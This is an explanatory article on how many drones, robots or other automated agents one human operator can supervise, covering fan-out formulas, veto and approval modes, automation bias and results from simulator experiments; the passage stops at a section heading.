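# How many automated agents one human operator can supervise

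## What does it mean for one person to supervise many agents?

An agent is any automated system that acts for a time without instruction, such as a drone, a warehouse robot, a driverless vehicle, or an AI program that works through a task by itself. One person can supervise several at once, and since the early 2000s researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to measure and predict how many. They usually call this operator capacity, meaning the largest number of agents one person can supervise while performance stays above a stated standard. The number depends heavily on the standard. An operator might keep twenty drones busy but notice a fault in only a few of them, and a researcher could report either figure as the number of drones one person can control.

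### Why the question arose

Military drones moved the crew from the aircraft to the ground. The Predator and the Shadow, which US forces flew heavily in the 2000s, each needed two operators (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*). One typically flies the aircraft while the other runs its cameras and sensors, according to *Teams*, a survey of research on people who work with robots. Planners wanted one operator to run several aircraft instead. In its 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft, the Office of the Secretary of Defense called for research into when it could let a single pilot do that.

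Interest in having one person supervise many agents comes from the staff it could save. In *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a July 2009 briefing for the US Air Force, Mathewson (2009) counted 570 pilots for 50 standing patrols by Reaper drones, with ten for each patrol and 70 more for the aircraft in transit. He estimated that 250 would be enough if one pilot could fly up to four aircraft. He compared the plan to a harbour where four people work one conventional crane and one person can run six automated ones. The saving is real only if a pilot with four aircraft does the job about as well as a pilot with one, which nobody had established.

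US civil regulations still bar anyone from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a preprint on software agents for engineering and flight operations.

### Supervisory control and its layers

An operator might supervise six drones as they search a stretch of coast for a missing fishing boat. She draws the search area on a map, the drones fly it without her steering them, and she occasionally steps in. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes, while automation does the moment-to-moment work.

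The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) set out in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army. The operator plans the search before launch, instructs the drones, monitors them, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. The roles affect one another, so if she draws the search area carelessly and two drones cover the same bay, she has more monitoring and correcting to do later.

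The work also divides by layer, and the layers matter more for counting. Cummings and colleagues describe three nested control loops:

- **Steering.** Someone or something has to keep each aircraft stable in the air, second by second.
- **Navigation.** Each drone needs a route that reaches its waypoints on time and stays out of forbidden airspace.
- **Mission decisions.** Somebody has to look at what the cameras show, judge whether a shape in the water is a boat, and choose what to do about it.

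Health monitoring, the continual check on such things as batteries and radio links, runs alongside these loops. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since a stalled drone can't follow a route. So if one of the six drones needs steering by hand, that comes first and takes most of the operator's attention, and the video from the other five goes unwatched. Health monitoring gets the lowest priority, becoming what Cummings and colleagues call "a distant, secondary task". They trace numerous Predator crashes to operators who had too much to do or attended to the wrong loop.

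Operators who each control ten drones can have very different jobs. One might enter every waypoint and study the video from all ten. Another might leave the routes to software and decide only which sightings deserve a closer look. A third might name the stretch of coast to search and wait for a result.

Published counts have the same problem. In the studies that Cummings and colleagues compared, one person handled between one and twelve vehicles. Every research team had automated the steering, generally without discussing it, but the teams left different amounts of the navigation and mission work to the operator. The count tended to rise as software took over more of that work. This trend is rough, because Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation themselves, after the fact, to studies that had other purposes. They also doubted that the raw counts could be compared meaningfully,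 because "control" meant different things in different studies.

### Approval mode and veto mode

Within any layer, software can do none, some or all of the work. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for this, which most later work borrows. It runs from the computer offering no help to the computer acting on its own and ignoring the human. Two steps near the middle come up often in arguments about oversight.

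In approval mode the system acts only after a person agrees. In veto mode it acts unless a person stops it in time. The older literature calls these management by consent and management by exception. Suppose one drone's camera picks up a shape that could be the fishing boat, and the software plans to send drone four down for a closer look. In approval mode, drone four keeps to its lane until the operator clicks to approve the plan. In veto mode, she sees a message that drone four will leave its lane in twenty seconds, with a button to cancel. The time between the announcement of an automated action and its execution is called the veto window. In the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles had a window of about 15 seconds.

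The modes differ when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is busy with drone two. In approval mode, drone four waits and the boat may drift, while in veto mode the action goes ahead without review. Approval is therefore the safer default for any one action, but it takes more of her attention. If each of the six drones sends a request every two minutes, she must answer one every twenty seconds. For this reason, Cummings and colleagues expected approval mode to saturate operators of many vehicles. They thought veto mode dangerous in uncertain settings such as military command, because people using it tend to stop checking. In experiments, which mode worked better has depended on the conditions.

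People often describe the same distinction in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act without her, and "on the loop" when it can act alone while she watches and may step in. These terms don't specify which of the system's tasks they cover. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, an Air Force official in charge of drone capabilities, described a change from a pilot flying a single aircraft to a person on the loop, in charge of a fleet of small drones that mostly run themselves. A human would still decide on airstrikes, so Baker's operator would be on the loop for steering and navigation and in the loop for the decision to fire.

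### Utilization, situation awareness and automation bias

Three further terms describe the operator's state. Utilization is the share of her working time she spends on tasks. If each of the six drones needs two minutes of her attention in every twenty, she is busy for twelve of those minutes, and her utilization is 60 per cent. Ten such drones would take up all her time, and an eleventh could get attention only at the expense of the others. The figure depends on what counts as a task. A researcher who counts only the handling of alerts would record zero utilization for an hour of tense, uneventful watching.

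Workload, by contrast, is how demanding the work is for the person doing it. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or physical signals. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a study of delivery-drone pilots, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) used sensors to record signals such as heart rate, breathing, eye movements and voice. They then estimated workload from these on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or above was overload and below 20 was underload.

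Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, treats these as three levels. The coast-search operator reaches the first when she sees that drone four has slowed. She reaches the second when she understands that a headwind is draining its battery, and the third when she realises that the drone will not get home. A larger fleet makes all three harder, because she must keep switching between single drones and the search as a whole.

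Some researchers measure awareness by asking people to rate their own. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, did this with people who monitored ground and air vehicles. Displays that signalled hazards by touch raised the ratings without raising workload. This is useful for designing control stations, but the ratings are incomplete evidence about oversight because people can't lower them for events they never noticed. Adams and colleagues used a harder test, asking their pilots questions with right and wrong answers while they worked.

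Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated system and was occasionally wrong. The aid improved people's performance overall, but about half the participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis from it. Approval mode does not eliminate this bias. In an experiment by Dunlap, described by Cummings and colleagues, operators had to accept or reject attack plans for a group of simulated armed drones. The plans were usually right, and the operators began accepting them automatically. Under higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets.

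### Three meanings of "how many"

The number of agents one person supervises can mean the number assigned to her, the number she keeps working, or the number whose errors she would catch. Writers often report these as one number.

The study by Adams and colleagues shows that the number of drones one pilot supervises can vary widely depending on what is counted. Six trained pilots from the delivery company Wing used Wing's own simulator. In the largest condition, the fleet held 446 drones and the software allowed each pilot up to 200 in flight, but on average about 76 were in the air, and never more than 96. The pilots did not actively keep the drones working, since the orders, routes and deliveries were automated. A pilot could pause further launches or order the drones to land, though the experimenters left the landing order out of the study.

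Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can keep working effectively at once. A simple formula estimates it from how long an agent runs by itself and how much attention it then needs. *Teams* treats fan-out as an upper bound that is valid for independent robots of one kind, and as only a guideline for designers. Some researchers the survey covers think the question is badly posed when the robots mainly gather information, because somebody still has to interpret what they send back. Others would instead ask how many people it takes to manage a given number of robots well.

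Oversight depends on the operator catching errors. A drone searching the wrong bay may have a perfect flight pattern, a full battery and a clean radio link, so by the usual measures it is still working. The operator is there to notice that the bay is wrong. Experimenters measure error detection least often. In most of the studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, expert observers judged whether the operators had performed acceptably, and only a few studies examined what happens when the automation is unreliable.

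Adams and colleagues came closer than most to testing supervision, by planting events and asking the pilots factual questions, and they concluded that adding drones did not harm the pilots' performance. The events were crewed aircraft coming near and a change in the weather, and no drone failed. Late in each session, the weather report changed to conditions that called for a pause in launches. In the sessions with fewer drones, four of the six pilots wrongly answered a question about two minutes after the change, generally because they had not yet noticed it or acted on it, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after it. Most did better in the session with more drones, which every pilot flew second, and the researchers attributed the improvement to learning.

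The overall scores don't show this, because pilots answered more than 92 per cent of the questions correctly in every condition. Two of the three recurring questions asked whether the pilot expected to change the state of the system soon, and the right answer was always no until the weather changed. A pilot who had stopped paying attention and said no every time would have scored well on them for fifty minutes.

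To measure how many errors an operator catches, an experimenter has to make agents fail and count the failures the operator notices. The failures have to be rare, because a person who has just seen three drones go wrong will watch the fourth more closely than operators do on an ordinary shift. But with six pilots and sessions of about an hour, a fault that occurred at a realistic rate might never come up.

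## Can the limit be calculated?

The number of agents a person can keep working is easier to calculate than the number whose errors she would catch. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich derived a formula for the first number from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore an agent before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she must attend to the agent to restore its performance to that level.

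### Deriving the formula

Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. One cycle lasts 75 seconds and takes up 15 seconds of her time, or a fifth of it. Olsen and Goodrich call this fraction robot attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If one drone takes a fifth of her time, five drones take all of it. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to:

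fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Here the limit is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 drones. The ratio is the number of other drones the operator can attend to while the first one flies alone, and the "+ 1" is the first drone. With six drones, she would leave each one alone for 75 seconds at a time, and it would perform below standard for the last 15.

A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a shorter version:

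fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long an agent makes effective progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. To connect this to neglect time, Olsen and Wood introduced overlap, the share of the interaction time during which the agent is also working:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

If the drone keeps flying its route while the operator instructs it, the overlap is 1. Its activity time is then 15 + 60 = 75 seconds, and 75 / 15 gives 5 again. The formulas always agree when the overlap is 1, because (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time equals neglect time / interaction time + 1.

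If the drone hovers until it has its instructions, the overlap is 0, the activity time is 60 seconds, and the shorter formula gives 4. The operator can still look after five drones, but on average one of them is hovering. So the neglect-time formula counts all the drones she looks after, while the activity-time formula counts only those making progress.

Olsen and Wood illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A car moves while the driver steers, so its overlap is 1, but its neglect time is close to zero, and its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, but may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very high.

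### What takes up the operator's time

Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts:

- **Monitoring and selection.** The operator reviews all the agents and decides which one needs her next.
- **Context switching.** She recalls what that agent was doing and works out what is going wrong.
- **Problem solving.** She plans what it should do.
- **Giving the command.** She enters the instruction.

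Monitoring and selection take longer with more agents. Context switching also takes longer, because the agents are in more varied situations. Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Planning time depends mainly on the difficulty of the task and how much the robot can work out for itself, and the time to enter a command hardly depends on fleet size.

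This makes the formula less simple than it looks, because interaction time depends on the number of drones, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. Suppose attending to a drone takes ten seconds plus one more for each drone in the fleet. With five drones that is 15 seconds, as before. If better software then doubled the neglect time to 120 seconds, the formula with a fixed 15 seconds would give nine drones. But with eight drones, each interaction would take 18 seconds, and attending to the other seven would take 126 seconds, which is longer than the neglect time. The operator could therefore manage only seven drones.

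Software could choose the next agent for the operator, but Olsen and Goodrich saw problems with this. If the software picks whichever robot is making the least progress, it will keep sending her to one with a broken wheel that she ought to abandon. She may also need longer to understand a robot's situation if she doesn't know why the software chose it.

### The maze races

Most of the interaction happens in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it. Instead, they divided measured activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. They estimated fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and averaging the number active over the session. If the formula was right, interaction effort would depend on the control interface and stay the same when only the robots changed.

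The researchers first tried to use neglect time, which they measured by giving a robot a random position and goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were much too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before they reached a dead end, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. The formula fitted better when the researchers timed each robot from one command until it stopped or received another.

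In the test, a player used robots to search a simulated maze, which stayed hidden until a robot explored it. The player dragged a goal marker for each robot, and a race ended when the robots had touched all ten targets. A "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. A "plan" robot detected obstacles within a certain radius and planned a path around them.

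Each race had eight participants, and each participant had 18 robots. Olsen and Wood gave cash prizes to the fastest, because in earlier sessions some paid students had made little effort. Every participant ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types. Olsen and Wood held one competition with an obstacle density of 35 per cent and another with a density of 22 per cent.

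| Robot | Obstacles | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied sixfold, while interaction effort stayed near 3. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the robots, but with eight participants they could easily have missed a modest difference.

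The interaction effort they computed is close to the average time between commands. Fan-out, as they measured it, is the robots' total active time divided by the length of the race. Average activity time is roughly the same total divided by the number of commands. Dividing activity time by fan-out cancels the total and leaves the length of the race divided by the number of commands. So the races show that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, and that better robots raised fan-out because each command kept them going for longer. An operator who waited longer between commands would also have a higher interaction effort, even if the interface was no harder to use.

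When Olsen and Wood reduced the screen resolution, so that players had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 46 per cent with simple robots and by about 25 per cent with the others. Fan-out fell to 1.12 for simple robots, 2.47 for bounce robots and 3.97 for plan robots. The uneven rise in effort contradicts the formula, since all the robots had the same interface. Their explanation was that people with a fan-out barely above one mostly steer a single robot and do little planning, which is a different kind of work.

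### Faster agents

Olsen and Wood then changed only the speed of the robots. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so it needs attention sooner. The last column of the table is speed multiplied by fan-out, which roughly measures how much ground the robots covered together in a given time.

| Robot | Speed | Activity time | Fan-out | Speed × fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
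| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 21.8 |
| Bounce | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

At the highest speed, people could not keep even one simple robot moving all the time. Tripling the speed of the simple robots gained almost nothing, because each command took a robot only as far as the next obstacle, and people couldn't give commands much faster. The bounce robots could solve some problems without help, but making them five times as fast increased the ground they covered by only about 80 per cent.

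Interaction effort for the bounce robots fell from 3.51 to about 2.5 as fan-out dropped. Olsen and Wood took this as a sign that, as they had expected, monitoring and context switching take less time when fewer robots are active.

A designer could also raise fan-out by slowing the robots down. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that this lengthens neglect time without making the robots any better. Slowing them is a poor choice if they need to reach a target quickly, though it might suit robots meant to study the rocks and trees along the way. Fan-out alone is therefore not enough to rank two fleets, because the larger one may get less done.

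### The plateau and task saturation

A more direct way to find the limit is to keep adding agents until the results stop improving, a point Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. Beyond it, the operator has no attention left, and more robots may make things worse if they still need some of it. To find a plateau somewhere between four and twelve robots, researchers would have to test each team size many times, with tasks that take from 20 minutes to several hours. Olsen and Wood therefore counted active robots instead.

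Results can also stop improving because the job has no use for more agents, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. Two robots are enough to reach two targets, however many the operator could control. In their early sessions, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, and the edge of the unexplored area had room for only a few, so the maze kept the fan-out low. Olsen and Wood avoided this by spreading the robots along the edges. They also kept the maze hidden, because in a visible maze people only had to send robots to known targets and the task saturated much sooner.

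In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested twelve people controlling two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots. People with six or eight robots also left more robots behind in the maze than people with two or four, so Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six.

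The neglect-time formula did not reliably predict the limit. Its estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session the data came from. People with two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which cut the neglect time short, while people with eight left the robots alone until they arrived. The estimates fell in the right range only for sessions with six or eight robots, when people already had about as many as they could handle, or more.

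### Predicting a team from a single robot

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured neglect time and interaction time for one robot and calculated the results for larger teams, to avoid having to test them. Forty students each drove a simulated robot through mazes. Whenever a student stopped attending to the robot, the software blocked access to it for a set time and gave the student a second robot or some arithmetic to do. The researchers could then plot how the first robot's performance declined while the student ignored it and how it recovered afterwards.

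The decay depended on how the student controlled the robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still at about 40 per cent of its capacity. A robot steered by joystick or given instructions for one junction at a time had dropped to almost nothing.

To get a neglect time from these curves, the researcher has to choose the lowest acceptable performance. A higher minimum shortens the neglect time and so lowers the fan-out.

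Crandall and colleagues also extended the calculation to teams of different robots. A team is feasible if the operator can ignore each robot long enough to attend to all the others. One operator can't supervise even two vehicles if one is a drone that can fly alone for 60 seconds and the other is a boat that needs 70 seconds of attention at a time.

The researchers measured 13 people controlling robots, either junction by junction or by marking a place for the robot to find its own way to. From these measurements they predicted how long a person with three robots would take to collect nine goals, for each mix of the two control methods. They tested the predictions by having 24 other people do the task. The predicted times were mostly close to the actual ones, and the predictions ranked the mixes in almost the right order.

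The predictions were wrong in the most complex mazes, when at least two of the three robots needed instructions at each junction. People finished much sooner than predicted because they parked the robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The calculation assumed that each robot had its own separate job, but in the experiment any robot could collect any goal.

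*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003), an earlier report on the experiment, found that a robot's performance peaked when it received a certain share of the operator's time and fell when it received more.

### What the formula leaves out

The standard formula assumes identical, independent agents and uses average times, as if every agent needed help on a regular schedule. In simulations for *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that the largest manageable team depends on how much the times vary and on the rule for choosing which robot to help next. The simulated maximum was never below the fan-out estimate. In practice, agents also lose time waiting for an operator who is busy or hasn't noticed them, which lowers the number she can keep working.

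The formula also doesn't measure whether the operator catches errors, which is a more serious omission for oversight. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving. This was reasonable in their maze because their robots never crashed and always moved closer to their assigned goal, but the same count could mislead elsewhere. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. Measured by current progress, the robot is performing well, so its neglect time is still running.

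Careless supervision can raise the calculated fan-out. An operator who distrusts her drones interrupts them often, which shortens their activity time and lowers her fan-out. If she stops checking them and steps in only when one halts, their activity time and her fan-out both rise, even if some drones are searching the wrong bay.

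## Why is the real limit lower than the formula gives?

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the formula gives a limit of five drones. That holds only if the operator turns to each drone as soon as its 60 seconds run out. She may be busy with another drone or not realise that this one needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to the formula and measured them in an experiment with four simulated strike drones.

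### Why agents wait

Suppose drone two's camera fails while the operator is planning a new route for drone five. Drone two waits in a queue until she has finished, then waits again while she works out what has happened and decides whether to send it home. If she missed the message about the camera, drone two keeps flying uselessly over the water until she notices, perhaps minutes later. Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays separately, as queue waiting, interaction waiting and waiting caused by loss of situation awareness.

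Queues form because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, however quickly they switch. Interaction waiting is short when the operator steers by hand and makes many small corrections, but it can be long when she has to plan a new mission. Unnoticed problems are the hardest to model, because an operator can lose track of her drones when she has too much to do or when she is bored from having too little.

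An engine failure is sudden, but a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope takes a drone a little further off course every minute. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) point out that an operator may not detect a gradual fault like this straight away. They also attribute a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia to delay. Ice had formed on the aircraft, and the extra work of dealing with an unusual condition made the operators respond too late.

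### Adding the waits to the formula

The corrected formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here means time spent in the queue plus the time before the operator notices a problem. It excludes the time she takes to decide, which is already part of the interaction time.

If each drone waits 15 seconds for the operator's attention, the limit falls from five to 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3. A 5-second wait would cut it to four, and a 45-second wait to two.

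The correction is less rigorous than the original derivation, which finds the point where the operator's time runs out. With three drones, each spends 60 seconds of a 90-second cycle alone, 15 waiting and 15 receiving attention. The operator is busy for only 45 seconds in every 90, so she has time for more drones, but the corrected formula counts the waiting as work. Cummings and Mitchell justify this by arguing that she should have been helping the drone then. They offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

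The wait also depends on the number of drones. Suppose a researcher measures a 15-second wait with five drones and concludes that the limit is three. With only three drones the queues would be shorter, and if the wait fell to 5 seconds, the formula would give a limit of four.

### The four-drone experiment

Each participant in the experiment supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets and had to strike each one within a short period. The participant watched a map on one screen and a schedule on another, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and answered questions from a simulated commander in a chat window. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time so that the whole mission fitted into half an hour.

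Cummings and Mitchell recruited twelve people, ten men and two women, with an average age of 26. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. These events included new targets, threat areas appearing on a drone's route, and faults that forced a drone to return to base. In the busier session, some events came in groups of two or three within a minute.

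The researchers also gave each participant one of four versions of the scheduling display, called manual, passive, active and super-active. Three people used each version.

| Version | What the participant saw | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of times and next actions | The participant |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | The participant |
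| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and advice on how to relieve them | The participant |
| Super-active | The timeline, with a notice before each weapon action | The software, unless the participant cancelled within 30 seconds |

The super-active version is a veto mode only for arming and firing, so participants still had to change routes and targets themselves. Cummings and Mitchell expected each step up in automation to reduce interaction and queue waiting. They expected participants to miss the fewest problems with the passive and active versions, which gave participants less to do than the manual version but kept them more involved than the super-active one.

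### Most of the waiting came from unnoticed problems

On average, drones waited 263.7 seconds because nobody had noticed a problem, 81.5 seconds during interactions and 35.0 seconds in the queue. These are most plausibly totals for a session, because Mitchell and colleagues describe the waits as accumulating over a session and the averages are in about the same proportions as their breakdown of total waiting. The averages add up to more than six minutes in a half-hour session, although waits by different drones could overlap.

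Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one. The queue's share rose from 5 to 11 per cent. Typically, a participant forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. Unnoticed waiting varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, nearly as large as the average.

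The researchers could measure this waiting because they had written the mission and knew when each drone needed help. A company running a real fleet could use its logs to time its operators' interactions and perhaps its queues. But the logs would not show problems that neither the software nor the operator had detected, so a limit calculated from them would probably be too high.

However, this measurement may overcount lost awareness. Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as interaction if the participant had selected that drone, and as queueing if the participant was busy with another drone and moved on promptly. They attributed every other wait to lost awareness. They would therefore have included waits in which a participant knew that a drone was in trouble and chose to leave it.

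Some participants did abandon drones. Cummings and Mitchell's earlier paper on the same experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describes two ways of coping with overload in the busier session, giving one participant as an example of each. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two people can't show which strategy is better in general, but the first participant neglected some drones partly by choice.

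Sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower performance scores, with a correlation of -0.89. The correlation for interaction waiting was weak and not statistically significant. The correlation for unnoticed waiting may overstate the effect of unnoticed problems, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting, which made some correlation inevitable.

Cummings and Mitchell then calculated the limit for the busier session with both formulas. Including the waits lowered it by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the display. A calculated limit of five drones would fall to about three at the low end of that range and to fewer than two at the high end.

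### Why the advice made things worse

In the calmer session, performance did not differ reliably between the four versions. In the busier session, people with the active version scored lower than the other three groups, even though they had the most help with planning. Those three groups did not differ reliably from one another.

The trouble came from a button that let participants ask for a later strike time. The chance of approval depended on how early they asked:

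chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding, one made five minutes ahead had about 49 per cent, and one made a minute ahead had about 12 per cent. Participants knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but they did not know the formula. Each reply took five seconds, during which they could not make another request.

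The active version highlighted periods when several drones would need the participant at once, and suggested which strike to delay. Each suggestion resolved one conflict but could create another later in the schedule. Participants with this version tried to perfect the whole schedule, and often kept asking for a delay until the last possible moment. In the busier session they made 27 requests on average, while no other group averaged more than 16. Conflicts predicted 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less certain than those in the next five minutes, but under pressure participants treated them all as equally likely.

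Mitchell and colleagues saw participants with the active and passive versions of the interface neglect the map and send drones straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed that a strike was due, but the drone was circling a different target. Participants with the manual version had to compare the times in a table with a clock on the map screen, so they looked back and forth constantly. Their awareness was better than the researchers had expected.

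The advice shortened some of the waiting, since people with the active version spent less time on interactions than those with the manual or passive version. In the busier session, however, they had more queue waiting than people with the passive version, and they missed the most problems. A designer who measured only how quickly participants handled each drone would have judged the advice a success.

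### The veto condition

People with the super-active version had the least total waiting and the highest average score, although in the busier session they reliably outscored only the people with the active version. Including the waits still cut their calculated limit by 36 per cent. The software could release a weapon on schedule, but the participant still had to notice when a new threat appeared or the commander withdrew a target.

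Withdrawn targets were the most direct test of the veto. Participants saw a red message and heard a sound when a target was withdrawn. Across all the groups, they wrongly destroyed one withdrawn target in the calmer session and seven in the busier one. People with the manual and super-active versions did this more often than the others, but the numbers were too small for a statistically significant difference. The super-active group still had the best overall performance score, which included penalties for destroying wrong targets.

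Cummings and Mitchell suspect that automation bias led people with the super-active version to leave arming and firing to the software without checking each release against the latest orders. Participants in this group correctly stopped 13 strikes, 5 with the cancel button and 8 by deleting the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the participants understood the mission well.

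The evidence on how aware people were with the super-active version is shaky. In the scheduling paper, Cummings and Mitchell report that this group understood the current situation best but was no better at predicting what came next. They say the scores came from participants' answers in the chat window. Mitchell and colleagues report the same statistics but say they came from an observer's ratings, which they had adopted because the answers and the ratings disagreed. The ratings also depended on how long drones had waited unnoticed, so they are not an independent check on the waiting results.

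### Four drones every time

Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so Cummings and Mitchell never observed how performance changed with fleet size. The reductions of 36 to 67 per cent are differences between the results of two formulas. The experiment shows that waiting was common and that most of it was not queueing, but it doesn't show that the corrected formula gives the right number.

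Only three people used each version, so one unusually good or careless participant could also change the ranking. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalize. They also warn that these measures depend heavily on the task, since the number of unexpected events alone made a large difference.

### Testing the corrected formula

Crandall and Cummings had a better test because they had varied the number of robots and found that people did best with four to six. Unlike the original formula, the corrected one, which includes waits, gave roughly the same estimate from every team size, but the estimate was too low. The estimate was stable because larger teams had both longer neglect times and longer waits, and these largely cancelled out.

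Their data also suggest why larger teams are harder to manage. People with eight robots spent about as long on each interaction as people with two (2.34 seconds less). The larger change was in which robot they chose to help. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot a participant should have helped next, and found that people chose that robot less often as the team grew. This happened even though the screen flagged robots that had reached their goals or were carrying an object but had not been told to leave the maze.

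They concluded that a prediction has to account for how well the operator divides her attention and how the robots perform with and without her. They modeled all three using data from one team size, then simulated each of the other sizes 10,000 times. The predictions followed the trend but were slightly pessimistic, and they were less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured. Predictions based on two robots were the worst, so you can learn little about a large team by testing a small one.

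### Splitting neglect time

Neglect time itself may be part of the problem. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that it mixes how long a robot can work by itself with how long the operator thinks it can.

An operator who misjudges how long the drones can fly alone lowers the limit. Each coast-search drone can fly alone for 60 seconds. If she trusts them for only 30 seconds, she interrupts them twice as often as she needs to, and the original formula gives 30 / 15 + 1 = 3. If she trusts them for 90 seconds, each one waits 30 seconds for her, and the corrected formula gives 60 / (15 + 30) + 1, or just over two. The maze players whom Olsen and Wood filmed made the first mistake when they redirected robots before the robots had reached a dead end.

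In the new model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out. The further an operator's estimate of that ability is from the robot's actual ability, the further her actual fan-out falls below the bound. Perkins and colleagues tested the model against the two most common older models and found it more accurate, while both older models overestimated fan-out. However, the original formula underestimated fan-out for the smallest teams in Crandall and Cummings's maze.

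In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) tested the approach in three experiments and again found it more accurate than the older models. He also extended the approach to operators who command robots in groups. Commanding in groups lets them handle more robots but makes it harder to see what any one robot is doing or to redirect it.

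In Perkins's model, engineers can test how long a drone flies safely alone before anyone supervises it, and calculate the upper bound from that. To find the number an operator will actually manage, they have to observe how long people at work leave each drone alone.

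## How many vehicles have people managed in simulator experiments?

Another way to find the limit is to give people more vehicles until their results get worse. Published limits range from one vehicle to 16, largely because some operators steered with a joystick and others only chose targets. According to *Teams*, few studies address the question directly, despite the attention it has received. ASSURE (2021), a university research group, reviewed the literature for the US Federal Aviation Administration to learn what a person must be able to do to supervise several drones in civil airspace.

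### One pilot with two drones

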